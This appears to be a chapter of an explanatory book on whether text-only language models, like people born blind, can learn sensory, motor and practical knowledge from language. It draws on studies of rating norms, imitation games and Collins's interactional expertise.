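People blind from birth learn words like "red" and "sparkle" from people who can see, much as the octopus learned "coconut" from the castaways. They are the closest human comparison to a text-only model, though not a very close one, because they can still touch, hear, smell and taste.

Blind people can understand more about light and color than the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought. He believed that no explanation could make a blind person understand either, and suggested that someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose "yellow" described how they feel to the touch. But in 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that people can perceive color only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue. They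 also judge the similarity of visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost exactly as sighted people do, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*.

### Do elephants have fur?

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this kind of knowledge in 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online. Working from the animals' names, participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and color. They also picked the animal whose shape differed most in each set of three, and said whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

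The researchers then counted how often people in each group had put the same two animals in one pile. The two groups' counts correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color. Sighted people made piles such as white animals (polar bear, sheep and swan) and pink animals (pig and flamingo). Blind people's piles showed no such grouping by color.

This is surprising, because color was the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people gave their color piles short, consistent labels such as "gray" and their shape piles long, varied ones. The chance that two randomly drawn descriptions matched was roughly 0.47 for color, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on color.

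Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Their mistakes fit this explanation. Ninety percent of the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers, but 30 percent said that elephants have fur and 50 percent said that hippos do, which is a reasonable guess about a mammal. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the odd shape, 65 percent of sighted people picked the parrot, while 63 percent of blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

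The argument against learning from descriptions assumes, however, that people often mention whatever they can easily describe. Because of reporting bias, they may hardly ever tell a blind friend that elephants are gray. Kim and colleagues say they know of no evidence for this, but the book counts for carrots and bananas suggest that people do leave out obvious colors. Kim and colleagues also cannot rule out an explanation that goes back to Locke. Blind people have felt round things but have never seen white, so they may learn more from the word "round" than from the word "white".

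Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied in 2019 that the statistics of words hold much of this information. A learner might then absorb it from ordinary talk, without memorizing descriptions or reasoning about kinds of animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) concluded that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colors of animals. Both could be largely right. "Hippo" and "bear" appear in some of the same contexts because both are large mammals, so word statistics should help with shape and texture, which tend to go with the kind of animal. They should help less with color, since swans and sheep are both white but have little else in common. A learner who relied on such statistics could also wrongly infer that hippos have fur, so the mistakes in the animal study don't show whether blind people reason about kinds or pick up patterns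 in how people talk.

### Colors that serve a purpose

Objects that nobody has ever talked about provide a better test. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study from the same laboratory with 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. When asked for the usual color of a banana, half of the blind participants and nearly all of the sighted ones said yellow. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same color, and thought this less likely for two books.

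The researchers then asked participants to imagine a remote island with its own kinds of objects, such as green gems that the islanders used for power, and to judge how likely a second object of the same kind was to be the same color. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, although neither group could have seen or heard of the objects before. Both must have learned something general about why things have the colors they do.

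In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Being colorful served a purpose for only one object in each pair. Blind adults, sighted adults and GPT-4 all gave more colors to the objects for which color served a purpose, and by about the same amount.

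On average, a blind participant's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted participant. GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with both blind and sighted participants'. The researchers also subtracted the estimate for one object in each pair from the estimate for the other, to see whether people and GPT-4 agreed about which pairs differ most:

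| Whose differences | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two groups of sighted people | 0.86 |
| Blind people and sighted people | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.23 (not statistically significant) |

By this measure GPT-4 was more like the people who had never seen colors, though 30 pairs is a small sample. The explanations also differed. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colorful, while a blind participant said that colors grab a child's attention. GPT-4 wrote that most of the manuals "I've seen" have a base color, an accent color and black text, presumably having learned to write "I've seen" from people who had seen manuals.

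Blind people can also learn some of what they cannot see by touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that they listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did, and gestured less often when asked to act out animals or things too large to handle. For things they could handle, they gestured as often as sighted people. A text-only model has no sense of touch, so it might lack much more than blind people do.

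### How to compare a model's ratings with people's

To test models on more than animals and colors, researchers usually use *rating norms*, which are published tables of people's average ratings of words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words for features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words for how much they experience what each word refers to by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, such as hunger. They also rated how much they experience it through actions of the leg, arm, torso, mouth and the rest of the head.

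Researchers give a model the same instructions and calculate the correlation between its ratings and people's. One common method compares only the order of the words. Suppose people rank five words by how strongly they associate them with smell, from coffee at the top down to justice, and a model produces its own ranking. If d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words, the correlation is

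ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n).

If the model swaps the top two words and agrees on the rest, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Pearson correlation also depends on how far apart the ratings are. Rating every word one point too high lowers neither correlation.

This kind of correlation covers one feature at a time. People may associate both pasta and roses with smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste is also considered. *Representational similarity analysis* compares several features at once by treating each word's ratings as coordinates. Suppose someone rates pasta 4 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 3 and 5, and roses 4 and 1. The distance from pasta to noodles is then 1, from pasta to roses 4, and from noodles to roses √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. The researchers use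 the model's ratings to calculate distances between the same pairs of words, then correlate the two lists of distances. The correlation is high if words that are close together in the person's ratings are also close together in the model's.

### From color words to thousands of concepts

Early results were encouraging. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models arranged color words in a way that partly matched how people perceive the colors. Raja Marjieh and colleagues then asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colors, tastes and sounds. The models' judgments correlated with people's for all six kinds of sensation tested, and their color judgments reproduced the color wheel.

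These studies covered only a few kinds of sensation. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2023 on about 4,442 words, using both sets of norms. According to the information available to the researchers, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images, though Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as text-only. When asked how much they experienced things, the models kept replying that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience them.

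For each feature, the researchers asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. With four models and 18 features, this made 72 comparisons:

| Features | Models no further from people than people are from each other | The same, for the two text-only models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as pleasantness and size | 16 of 28 | 6 of 14 |
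| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on sensory and motor features.

A success here means only that the statistical test found no shortfall, and small samples can hide one. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people to compare for each non-sensorimotor feature but fewer than 200 for each sensory or motor feature, so a shortfall was easier to miss on the sensory and motor features. The models nearly always fell short on those features anyway, which makes the main result stronger. Another person is also a fairly low standard to match, since one person's ratings are quite noisy.

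Representational similarity analysis gave a more mixed result. The two OpenAI models were only slightly less similar to people on sensory features than on non-sensorimotor ones, but much less similar on motor features. The two Google models were much less similar on both. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than sensations, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, though both could be true.

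Models have improved a lot since 2023. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 newer models to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, from color and taste to morality and time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best; its ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The researchers estimate that the ratings of two separate panels of people would correlate at about 0.87.

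Some of the text-only models also did well on the senses, if they were large enough. The table shows correlations with people's ratings for two families of text-only models, with their sizes in billions of parameters:

| Model | Five sensory features | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 |

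Text can therefore teach models more about sensory features than the poor ratings from GPT-3.5 and PaLM suggested. The weakness in motor features has lasted longer. Larger models were no better at rating self-motion, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is multimodal, reached only 0.12. Self-motion is only one feature, though, and a model might do better on questions about particular parts of the body.

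### Does learning from images help?

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in features that people associate with sight. For example, the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of word concreteness rose from 0.71 to 0.93. How strongly people associate a feature with sight accounted for 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and for 26 percent of the variation between PaLM and Gemini.

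We would expect this pattern if images had helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not fully disclosed. The Llama and Qwen results show that sensory ratings can also improve sharply without images. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

More closely matched models show little benefit from images. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only Qwen3 models with same-size versions that can process images. The text-only models gave better ratings, with average correlations of 0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair and 0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller. The versions may differ in other parts of their training, so this doesn't show that images did any harm.

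Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared text-only models with versions to which developers had added vision. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Across four such pairs of models, the ones with vision scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average.

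The best of the 30 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 percent right, compared with 86 percent for people. That model dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do. It may also have had an advantage, since the researchers had used it to suggest questions. The kinds of questions that models did badly on are more informative. Nearly all of the models did worse on visual questions than on questions about the other senses, especially if the questions involved rotating a shape or picturing a posture. One question was whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Anyone can find out by trying it, but writers have little reason to mention it.

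These tests probably understate what images contribute, because every question is in words. A model trained on photographs may be able to recognize a pineapple in a new photograph, even if it rates the word "pineapple" no better than a text-only model does.

### What comes to mind without being asked

A rating question names the feature and asks only for a number. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested which features models bring up themselves. They asked models for four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into four categories. For "sympathy," "hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association. They then checked, for each category, whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from models.

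The best model reached an average correlation of only 0.38, while the researchers estimate that two panels of people would reach 0.97. The human answers came from an earlier study of German words, so translation may have lowered the models' scores. But a second experiment, based on another study with different words and categories, gave almost the same result, 0.37 against 0.92. Larger models were no better, and in the first experiment the two Qwen3 models with vision did slightly worse than their text-only counterparts.

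About a third of people's answers concerned emotions and other internal states, compared with 13.5 percent each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly half of these models' answers were verbal associations, compared with about a quarter of people's. The models gave roughly as many sensorimotor answers as people did, but often for different words.

To rule out word choice as the explanation, the researchers looked at 93 nouns that appeared in both the rating and listing tasks. The models reached 78 percent of the human level when rating these nouns and 32 percent when listing associations with them. So the models had information about the senses and emotions that they did not use as people do.

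*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a similar gap in people born blind. In an earlier study, most of them could name the colors of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use color when they sorted these foods into groups. People may rely less on a fact they have only heard about than on one they see every day.

However, people and models could know the same things and still mention different ones. Some of the gap seems to come from the training that turns text predictors into assistants. Two small models scored 0.41 and 0.45 before that training, and 0.37 and 0.36 after it. The instructions also affect the scores. Asking for what an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.27 to 0.34, whereas asking for memories of personal experience lowered the scores of all three models tested. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that the gap is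 specific to abstract words, but no model scored above 0.53 on concrete words, where people score 0.92.

They also looked inside two Gemma 3 models for features of the activations that track people's ratings. They found some for every kind of rating, including the sensory ones, even though the smaller model's own sensory ratings were no better than chance. These features may reflect hidden knowledge, but a good match could also be luck, because the researchers picked the best from a large number of candidates. One of the sensory features responded mainly to words for food, and a feature like that can match people's ratings of taste and smell fairly well just by tracking the topic.

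### Telling a model to "see"

A prompt can bring out more of this information. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models the caption of a picture, told them to imagine seeing what it describes, and let them write a continuation. They then compared the models' activations with those of a model trained only on images, using the measure of shared nearest neighbors that Huh and colleagues had used. They did the same with captions of sound recordings, a prompt to imagine hearing what the caption describes, and a model trained only on sound.

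Telling the text-only model to see made its activations more like the image model's and less like the sound model's. Telling it to hear had the opposite effect. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and its activations resembled those for captions about a lizard in Sri Lanka and a cultural center in South Korea. When told to see, it wrote about fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and its activations resembled those for other dishes, as the image model's did.

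This effect appeared only as the model wrote. When the researchers took its activations before it had written anything, the cues made those activations less similar to the other models'. Removing sensory words from the continuations weakened the effect, and adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the sensory details had to suit the scene. The simplest explanation is that the cue leads the model to describe what the thing looks or sounds like, and its activations then reflect that description. The text-only model therefore had relevant visual information that it did not use without the cue, but the experiment doesn't show that it formed anything like a mental picture.

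The practical benefit was small. In a separate test, a Qwen3 model answered yes-or-no questions about images from captions alone. Its accuracy rose from 64.8 to 67.1 percent when it was told to imagine seeing the scene.

### Had the models already read the answers?

The Glasgow and Lancaster Norms came out years before researchers tested these models on them, and the ratings for the 751 nouns are also published. A model that had memorized the tables could give good ratings without having learned anything from how people use the words. Xu and colleagues got broadly similar results when they repeated some of their tests with other norms, but those were public too.

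The pattern of failures counts against simple memorization. The Lancaster Norms include ratings for both the senses and parts of the body, so a model that had memorized them should do well on both. The 14 features in the newer rating test also come from one study. If the larger Llama and Qwen models had improved by memorizing its results, their self-motion ratings should have improved along with their sensory ratings, but the self-motion ratings got worse. Partial memorization is still possible and could have inflated the best scores somewhat.

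Testing models on new data avoids this problem. Hauptman and colleagues collected new estimates from people of how colorful objects are and published them in 2025, so the June 2023 version of GPT-4 they tested could not have learned from them. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with people's. That is lower than many of the correlations with published norms, but it is better evidence that a model can learn something about appearance without being trained on the answers. Researchers could do the same for taste, smell and movement by collecting ratings of new words or of unusual descriptions, such as "a wet wool glove."

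### Knowing about a sensation

Even if a model has never read the norms, its ratings may show only that it knows how people talk about sensations. Someone born without a sense of smell can confidently say that people experience coffee largely by smelling it, because everyone around them talks about the smell. Xu and colleagues were asking for this kind of knowledge when they asked their models how much human beings experience something. They reply that a model still has to use its own internal representations to answer, which is true, but the person who cannot smell also has to use their own.

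Good ratings rule out the confusion that Locke imagined. Someone who thought "yellow" described a texture would rate it high for touch and low for sight. Similarity judgments can show more, such as whether someone knows that orange lies between red and yellow. But someone who knew only this could not pick out yellow on first seeing it, just as the octopus could not pick out a coconut.

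## Can you gain a practitioner's understanding by talking without doing?

Someone who has never seen yellow may still talk about it so well that nobody notices. Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, and his colleague Robert Evans argue that talk can also give people some tacit knowledge. They think an outsider can gain it by fully mastering a field's language through long conversation with practitioners, without learning to do the work.

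Such an outsider has interactional expertise. Collins and Evans contrast this with *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work itself, such as building a gravitational-wave detector. Contributory experts have both kinds, because they must talk to colleagues whose jobs they cannot do. The director of a large physics project relies mainly on interactional expertise when choosing between technologies that other people will build. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, adds that the committees he watched made technical decisions by talking. They did no experiments or calculations, though someone might report the results of some.

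The boldest version of the claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that in any test involving only language, a person who has learned by talking could in principle do as well as a person who practices. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, describe this as a conjecture that may be wrong. Collins imagines someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth, and who spends years discussing tennis with tennis players. If the hypothesis is right, that person could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, without being able to play it.

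### An argument about noise

Collins based the idea partly on his own experience. He began following gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and by the late 1990s he was discussing technical questions with them, although he had never built their apparatus or done their calculations. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometers long. Borrowing the criticisms of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins said that the physicists did not yet understand noise well enough to build such large machines. Barish replied that a 40-meter prototype had already reduced the noise almost to the level they needed, and that the new detectors would be a hundred times longer, which would provide the remaining improvement.

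Collins questioned this seemingly decisive point by asking whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, an arrangement the large detectors would need to have enough light. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on that arrangement. "Of course," Barish said, though he thought hard work could deal with such noise and that it did not threaten the project.

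Most readers can follow Barish's argument once someone explains it, but they would not know what to ask next. Collins uses the exchange to show that interactional expertise takes much more than understanding a clear explanation. His own expertise also had limits. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he has since called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

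### Passing as someone else

To test for interactional expertise more systematically, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game, on which Alan Turing had based his test for computers. In the original game, a judge questions a hidden man and woman, and the man pretends to be a woman. In Collins and Evans's version, the judge has a certain ability and questions two hidden people, one who also has it and one who pretends to. The judge usually decides which is which after about six to eight questions.

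In some of the games in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006), color-blind people pretended to have normal color vision. In others, people without perfect pitch (the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison) pretended to have it. Judges could not tell the color-blind people from people with normal vision, but they could identify the people without perfect pitch.

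Both groups of pretenders lacked the perception they were talking about, so that alone cannot explain why only the color-blind group passed. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to how much contact each group had with people who have the perception. Color-blind people have grown up surrounded by talk about color, but perfect pitch is rare, so people without it have had little contact with anyone who has it.

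However, most color-blind people confuse only some colors, so they had more relevant experience to draw on than the people without perfect pitch did. A reviewer in American Scientist also found it strange to treat normal color vision as a form of contributory expertise, and it is very different from a skill like building a laser.

People who have been blind since early childhood are a harder case. Collins and Evans did not really believe the strong hypothesis, and they tested blind people to find where it failed. Blind people passed as sighted 86 percent of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13 percent of the time. The groups were small, but the gap is large. If personal experience mattered most, we would expect the opposite result, because sighted people can close their eyes and get some idea of what it is like not to see, while someone blind from birth cannot get a similar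 idea of seeing. But blind people have spent their lives talking with sighted people.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues got a less favorable result in *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021). They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant, pretending to be sighted, described making eye contact with the driver of a turning car. The researchers then gave the descriptions, one at a time, to 221 judges, who had to say whether each was genuine.

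Sighted judges could tell blind people pretending to be sighted from people who really were, though not easily. Their performance was equivalent to about 63 correct decisions in 100 for a judge with no bias toward either answer, where guessing gives 50. Blind judges could not reliably tell the same descriptions apart, but they were better at spotting sighted people pretending to be blind, with the equivalent of about 68 correct decisions in 100.

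The two studies are hard to compare, because Arsal and colleagues' judges could not ask questions of their own. That should have made the pretenders harder to catch, yet sighted judges caught some of them. The topic may partly explain this. Sighted people seldom explain how they look at traffic before they step off the curb, so even a lifetime of conversation with them may include little about it. If so, an outsider can learn from talk only what practitioners put into it, and whether the outsider passes will depend on what the judge asks about.

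### Seven questions about gravitational waves

Collins also took the test himself, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist emailed seven technical questions, through an intermediary, to Collins and to another physicist. Nine more physicists then compared the two sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

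The test's conditions helped Collins. The rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked who had supervised his doctorate, and the organizers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Leaving out mathematics seems a serious omission in a test of physics. Collins replied to this objection in a separate study, which Cardiff University's *Publications* summarizes. He asked physicists how well they had understood the mathematics in the last paper they read, and concluded that a physicist can rely on colleagues for much of it. That may be true of a field as a whole, but the test did not check whether Collins could recognize an incorrect calculation.

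His success also doesn't show that conversation alone taught him, since he had spent years at the physicists' conferences and had watched some of their experiments. Collins and Evans recognize that this makes the strong hypothesis hard to test. A success supports it only if the person learned purely from language, and a failure counts against it only if the person had every opportunity to learn that way. Few people meet either condition. The sociologist Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical exposure to a field tend to understand it better, but Collins and Evans point out that those people have usually heard more of the talk too.

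### How much body does the talker need?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that anyone could understand a practice without engaging in it. From 1967 on, he argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. In one of his examples, a lion could not share our concept of a chair, because its knees do not bend the way ours do.

Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, answered Dreyfus with the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and had hardly used her hands, yet she spoke fluently and intelligently. Lenat concluded that a computer could become fluent without a humanlike body. Collins agreed that such a body was unnecessary, but he thought computers could not be intelligent because nobody could bring them up in a society.

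Collins (2020) explains in *Interactional Imogen* that Dreyfus failed to distinguish a community from its members. English has the word "chair" because most of its speakers sit on chairs. If nobody had ever sat on one, there would be no talk of chairs to learn. But one person who has never sat on a chair can learn the word from people who have, and so could a lion cub that grew up among people, if it could learn to talk.

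His best argument is that modern work depends on people understanding specialties they don't practice. In a large scientific project, each specialist practices only one or two of the specialties involved, but has to understand the others well enough to coordinate with the people who do. If people could understand only what they had done themselves, such projects would be impossible. Dreyfus's position also implied that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

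The philosopher Evan Selinger gave a better reply than Dreyfus did. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), a four-part exchange, he argues that bodies matter when people first acquire language. Madeleine could not see, but she had a front and a back, and she could feel movement and the pull of gravity. Selinger challenges Collins to show how something with no body at all could become fluent in any language. No human example can meet that challenge, because every human has a body.

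Collins answers that these basic senses don't support Dreyfus's claim about particular skills. A coach who has never played tennis has them too, so they give no reason to think a coach must have played. This seems right, but it doesn't address Selinger's own point about first languages. Selinger also suggested that people extrapolate from activities they have practiced to ones they have not. Collins objects that this would let anyone who had done anything understand everything. But extrapolation could work better between similar activities. A physicist who builds mirrors might understand a colleague who builds lasers partly because their jobs are alike. If so, the success of large projects is weaker evidence for what talk alone can do.

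By 2020 Collins thought he had agreed with Lenat too quickly. Cats and dogs live among people who talk to them, but none has learned to speak, which Collins attributes to their brains. Madeleine had a human brain, which had evolved in a species with human bodies and speech, and a computer does not start with that advantage. He still thinks a machine built to work like such a brain might learn a society's ways from conversation alone. He notes that nobody who thinks a body is necessary has said which senses that body would need.

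Madeleine's case cannot settle this, and it is weak evidence even about people. Sacks was mainly interested in her hands, which she learned to use only late in life, and he did not test how well she understood activities she had never tried. Collins and Evans therefore do not consider his account a reliable source. It is also unclear how she learned. Collins credits long conversations with her carers, but Sacks also reported that other people had read to her a great deal. If she learned mainly from books, the way she learned was closer to how a language model learns.

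### Reading the record and joining in

In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins argued that recent successes in AI had not reproduced human intelligence. He explained in an interview for BCS's *Artifictional intelligence* that human intelligence is essentially collective, whereas engineers were trying to copy the brain. He had earlier predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until somebody found a way to embed it in social life, and as late as 2016 he called fluent speech in computers "a distant dream."

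Language models then became fluent without living in any society. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledges their "startling improvements in language handling" and says they could keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. He now objects that they have no moral compass, because they produce fabrications as fluently as facts.

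His older work suggests another objection, that reading is a poor substitute for taking part. Specialists ignore some published papers that look just like the others in a journal, and an outsider who only reads can't tell which ones. Cardiff University summarizes a study by Martin Weinel of a case where this did great harm. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read scientific papers about the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals and clinics from using it to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. The papers were real, but Mbeki mistook the views of a few mavericks for one side of a live scientific controversy.

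A language model is in a better position than Mbeki was, because it learns from far more than a handful of papers. Its training text includes reviews, textbooks and online arguments in which practitioners correct one another. If specialists ignore a paper, later writers will hardly mention it, and a model can learn from that too. Collins says that people pick up much of their practical understanding from practitioners' "words and silences." But specialists may already have dismissed a paper published last week in conversations and private emails, while the public record contains only the paper, and it takes time for their silence about it to become noticeable. A model is therefore likely to be weakest on the newest questions, especially in small fields whose members mostly talk among themselves. Recordings of those conversations would help, just as customer support chat logs helped the assistant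 trained on them.

Collins also had his own mistakes corrected in conversation, as when he raised an objection and Barish told him what was wrong with it. A model that only predicts text can learn how Barish answered Collins, but nobody replies to what the model itself says. Training on people's ratings does correct a model's own answers, though the raters may not be practitioners. Users often correct chatbots, but a correction usually affects only that conversation. Physicists would soon stop talking to a person who invented results in front of them. A model faces no such consequence unless its developers build one into its training, which may be partly why it fabricates so fluently.

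*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026), which follows the same line of argument, uses the Monty Hall problem to test what models do when a familiar answer no longer fits. In this puzzle, a game show has a prize behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The player should then switch to the remaining door, which raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. This answer is so famous that a model may give it even when a small change to the puzzle has made it absurd. If the doors were made of glass, for example, a player who had picked the door with the prize could see it and should not switch.

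The researchers gave a new version to a panel of models and a panel of people, and the two groups responded very differently. The researchers expect models to catch up soon, because people will write about the new version and models will learn from what they write. They conclude that the intelligence is in the humans.

But if later models solve the puzzle, that could also be because they reason better. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to keep a puzzle out of print and give it to each new generation of models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition is already some evidence that not all of a model's abilities are copied from what people have written.

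Collins's own standards make it hard for him to deny that a model that passed a good imitation game would have some understanding. In 1990 he defended Turing-type tests, arguing that we judge other people by how well they interact with us, without examining what is inside them. He and Evans also say that we should test understanding of a practice in conversation. If seven good answers were evidence that Collins understood gravitational-wave physics, seven equally good answers from a model should be some evidence that it does too.

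They should count for less, however, because a model may have read answers to very similar questions. The argument with Barish suggests a harder test. Physicists could present a model with an open, unpublished dispute, ask it what should be investigated next, and see whether it drops a bad objection when they explain the mistake. Later experiments could show whether its judgments were sound. A model that did well would have a strong claim to interactional expertise, whatever it had learned from. But Collins passed his test without being able to build a detector, and a model could do the same.

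## Can physical skill be learned or taught through words alone?

A physicist who builds detectors has contributory expertise, and some of it is in her hands. Whether words could pass it to someone else depends on what we count as having the skill. Riding a bicycle involves three abilities that are easy to confuse:

- **Stating a rule:** saying that a rider stays up by steering toward the tilt along a curve of radius r ∼ v²/α.
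- **Predicting an outcome:** saying what will happen if the rider does a particular thing. If she wants to go right and simply turns the handlebars to the right, the wheels roll out from under her and she tips to the left. Riders actually begin a right turn by steering slightly left for a moment, though few of them know it.
- **Controlling a body in real time:** sensing the tilt and correcting it before it grows.

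A person can state rules and predict outcomes as slowly as they like, but the bicycle sets the pace for controlling it. Treat the rider and bicycle as a pole that pivots on the ground, with its weight at height h. Without any steering, a small tilt α grows according to

α″ = (g/h) α,

where α″ is the acceleration of the tilt and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. If the weight is one meter up, a tilt of 1 degree becomes 2 degrees in about 0.4 seconds and more than 11 degrees in one second. A friend who works out the right correction and shouts it a second late has stated the rule and predicted the outcome correctly, but the rider is already falling.

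### Experts and the rules they teach

Hubert Dreyfus denied that anyone could understand a practice without engaging in it. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. A slightly better driver also listens to the engine, although no instructor can say exactly what to listen for. A proficient driver sees at once that she is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide how to respond. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without deciding to.

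Their case against programming such skills goes roughly like this:

1. Beginners need rules that they can apply without experience.
2. With practice, people come to recognize whole situations and respond as they did in similar ones that went well.
3. Experts therefore stop using the rules. If someone asks them for rules, they fall back on the ones they needed as beginners.
4. So a program built from experts' rules will never perform like an expert.

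To support step 3, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a strong opponent. This shows that Kaplan didn't need to reason consciously about his moves. But a rule might still describe what his brain was doing, as the cyclist's case suggests.

Step 4 was false for chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using largely hand-written rules for judging positions. The rules were crude compared with Kasparov's judgment, but the computer applied them to about 200 million positions a second.

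The argument also doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which learn from examples, much as step 2 says people do. Dreyfus recognized this and later objected that a network would generalize from its examples as we do only if it had a body and needs like ours. A simpler worry about text-only models is that they learn only from what people have written about wet bends, while an expert driver has driven through thousands of them.

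### An object on a pushed table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that people had written far too little about basic physical facts. In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he used the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move if you push the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and he concluded that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

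But physics textbooks do explain it, usually with a crate on the back of a truck. Friction carries the object along as long as the table's acceleration a satisfies

a ≤ μg,

where μ measures how well the two surfaces grip. For a μ of 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 meters per second squared. If someone jerks the table harder than that, the object slides. Ordinary writing also contains indirect evidence. Nobody would write about a waiter wheeling a dessert trolley to a table if the desserts stayed behind in the kitchen.

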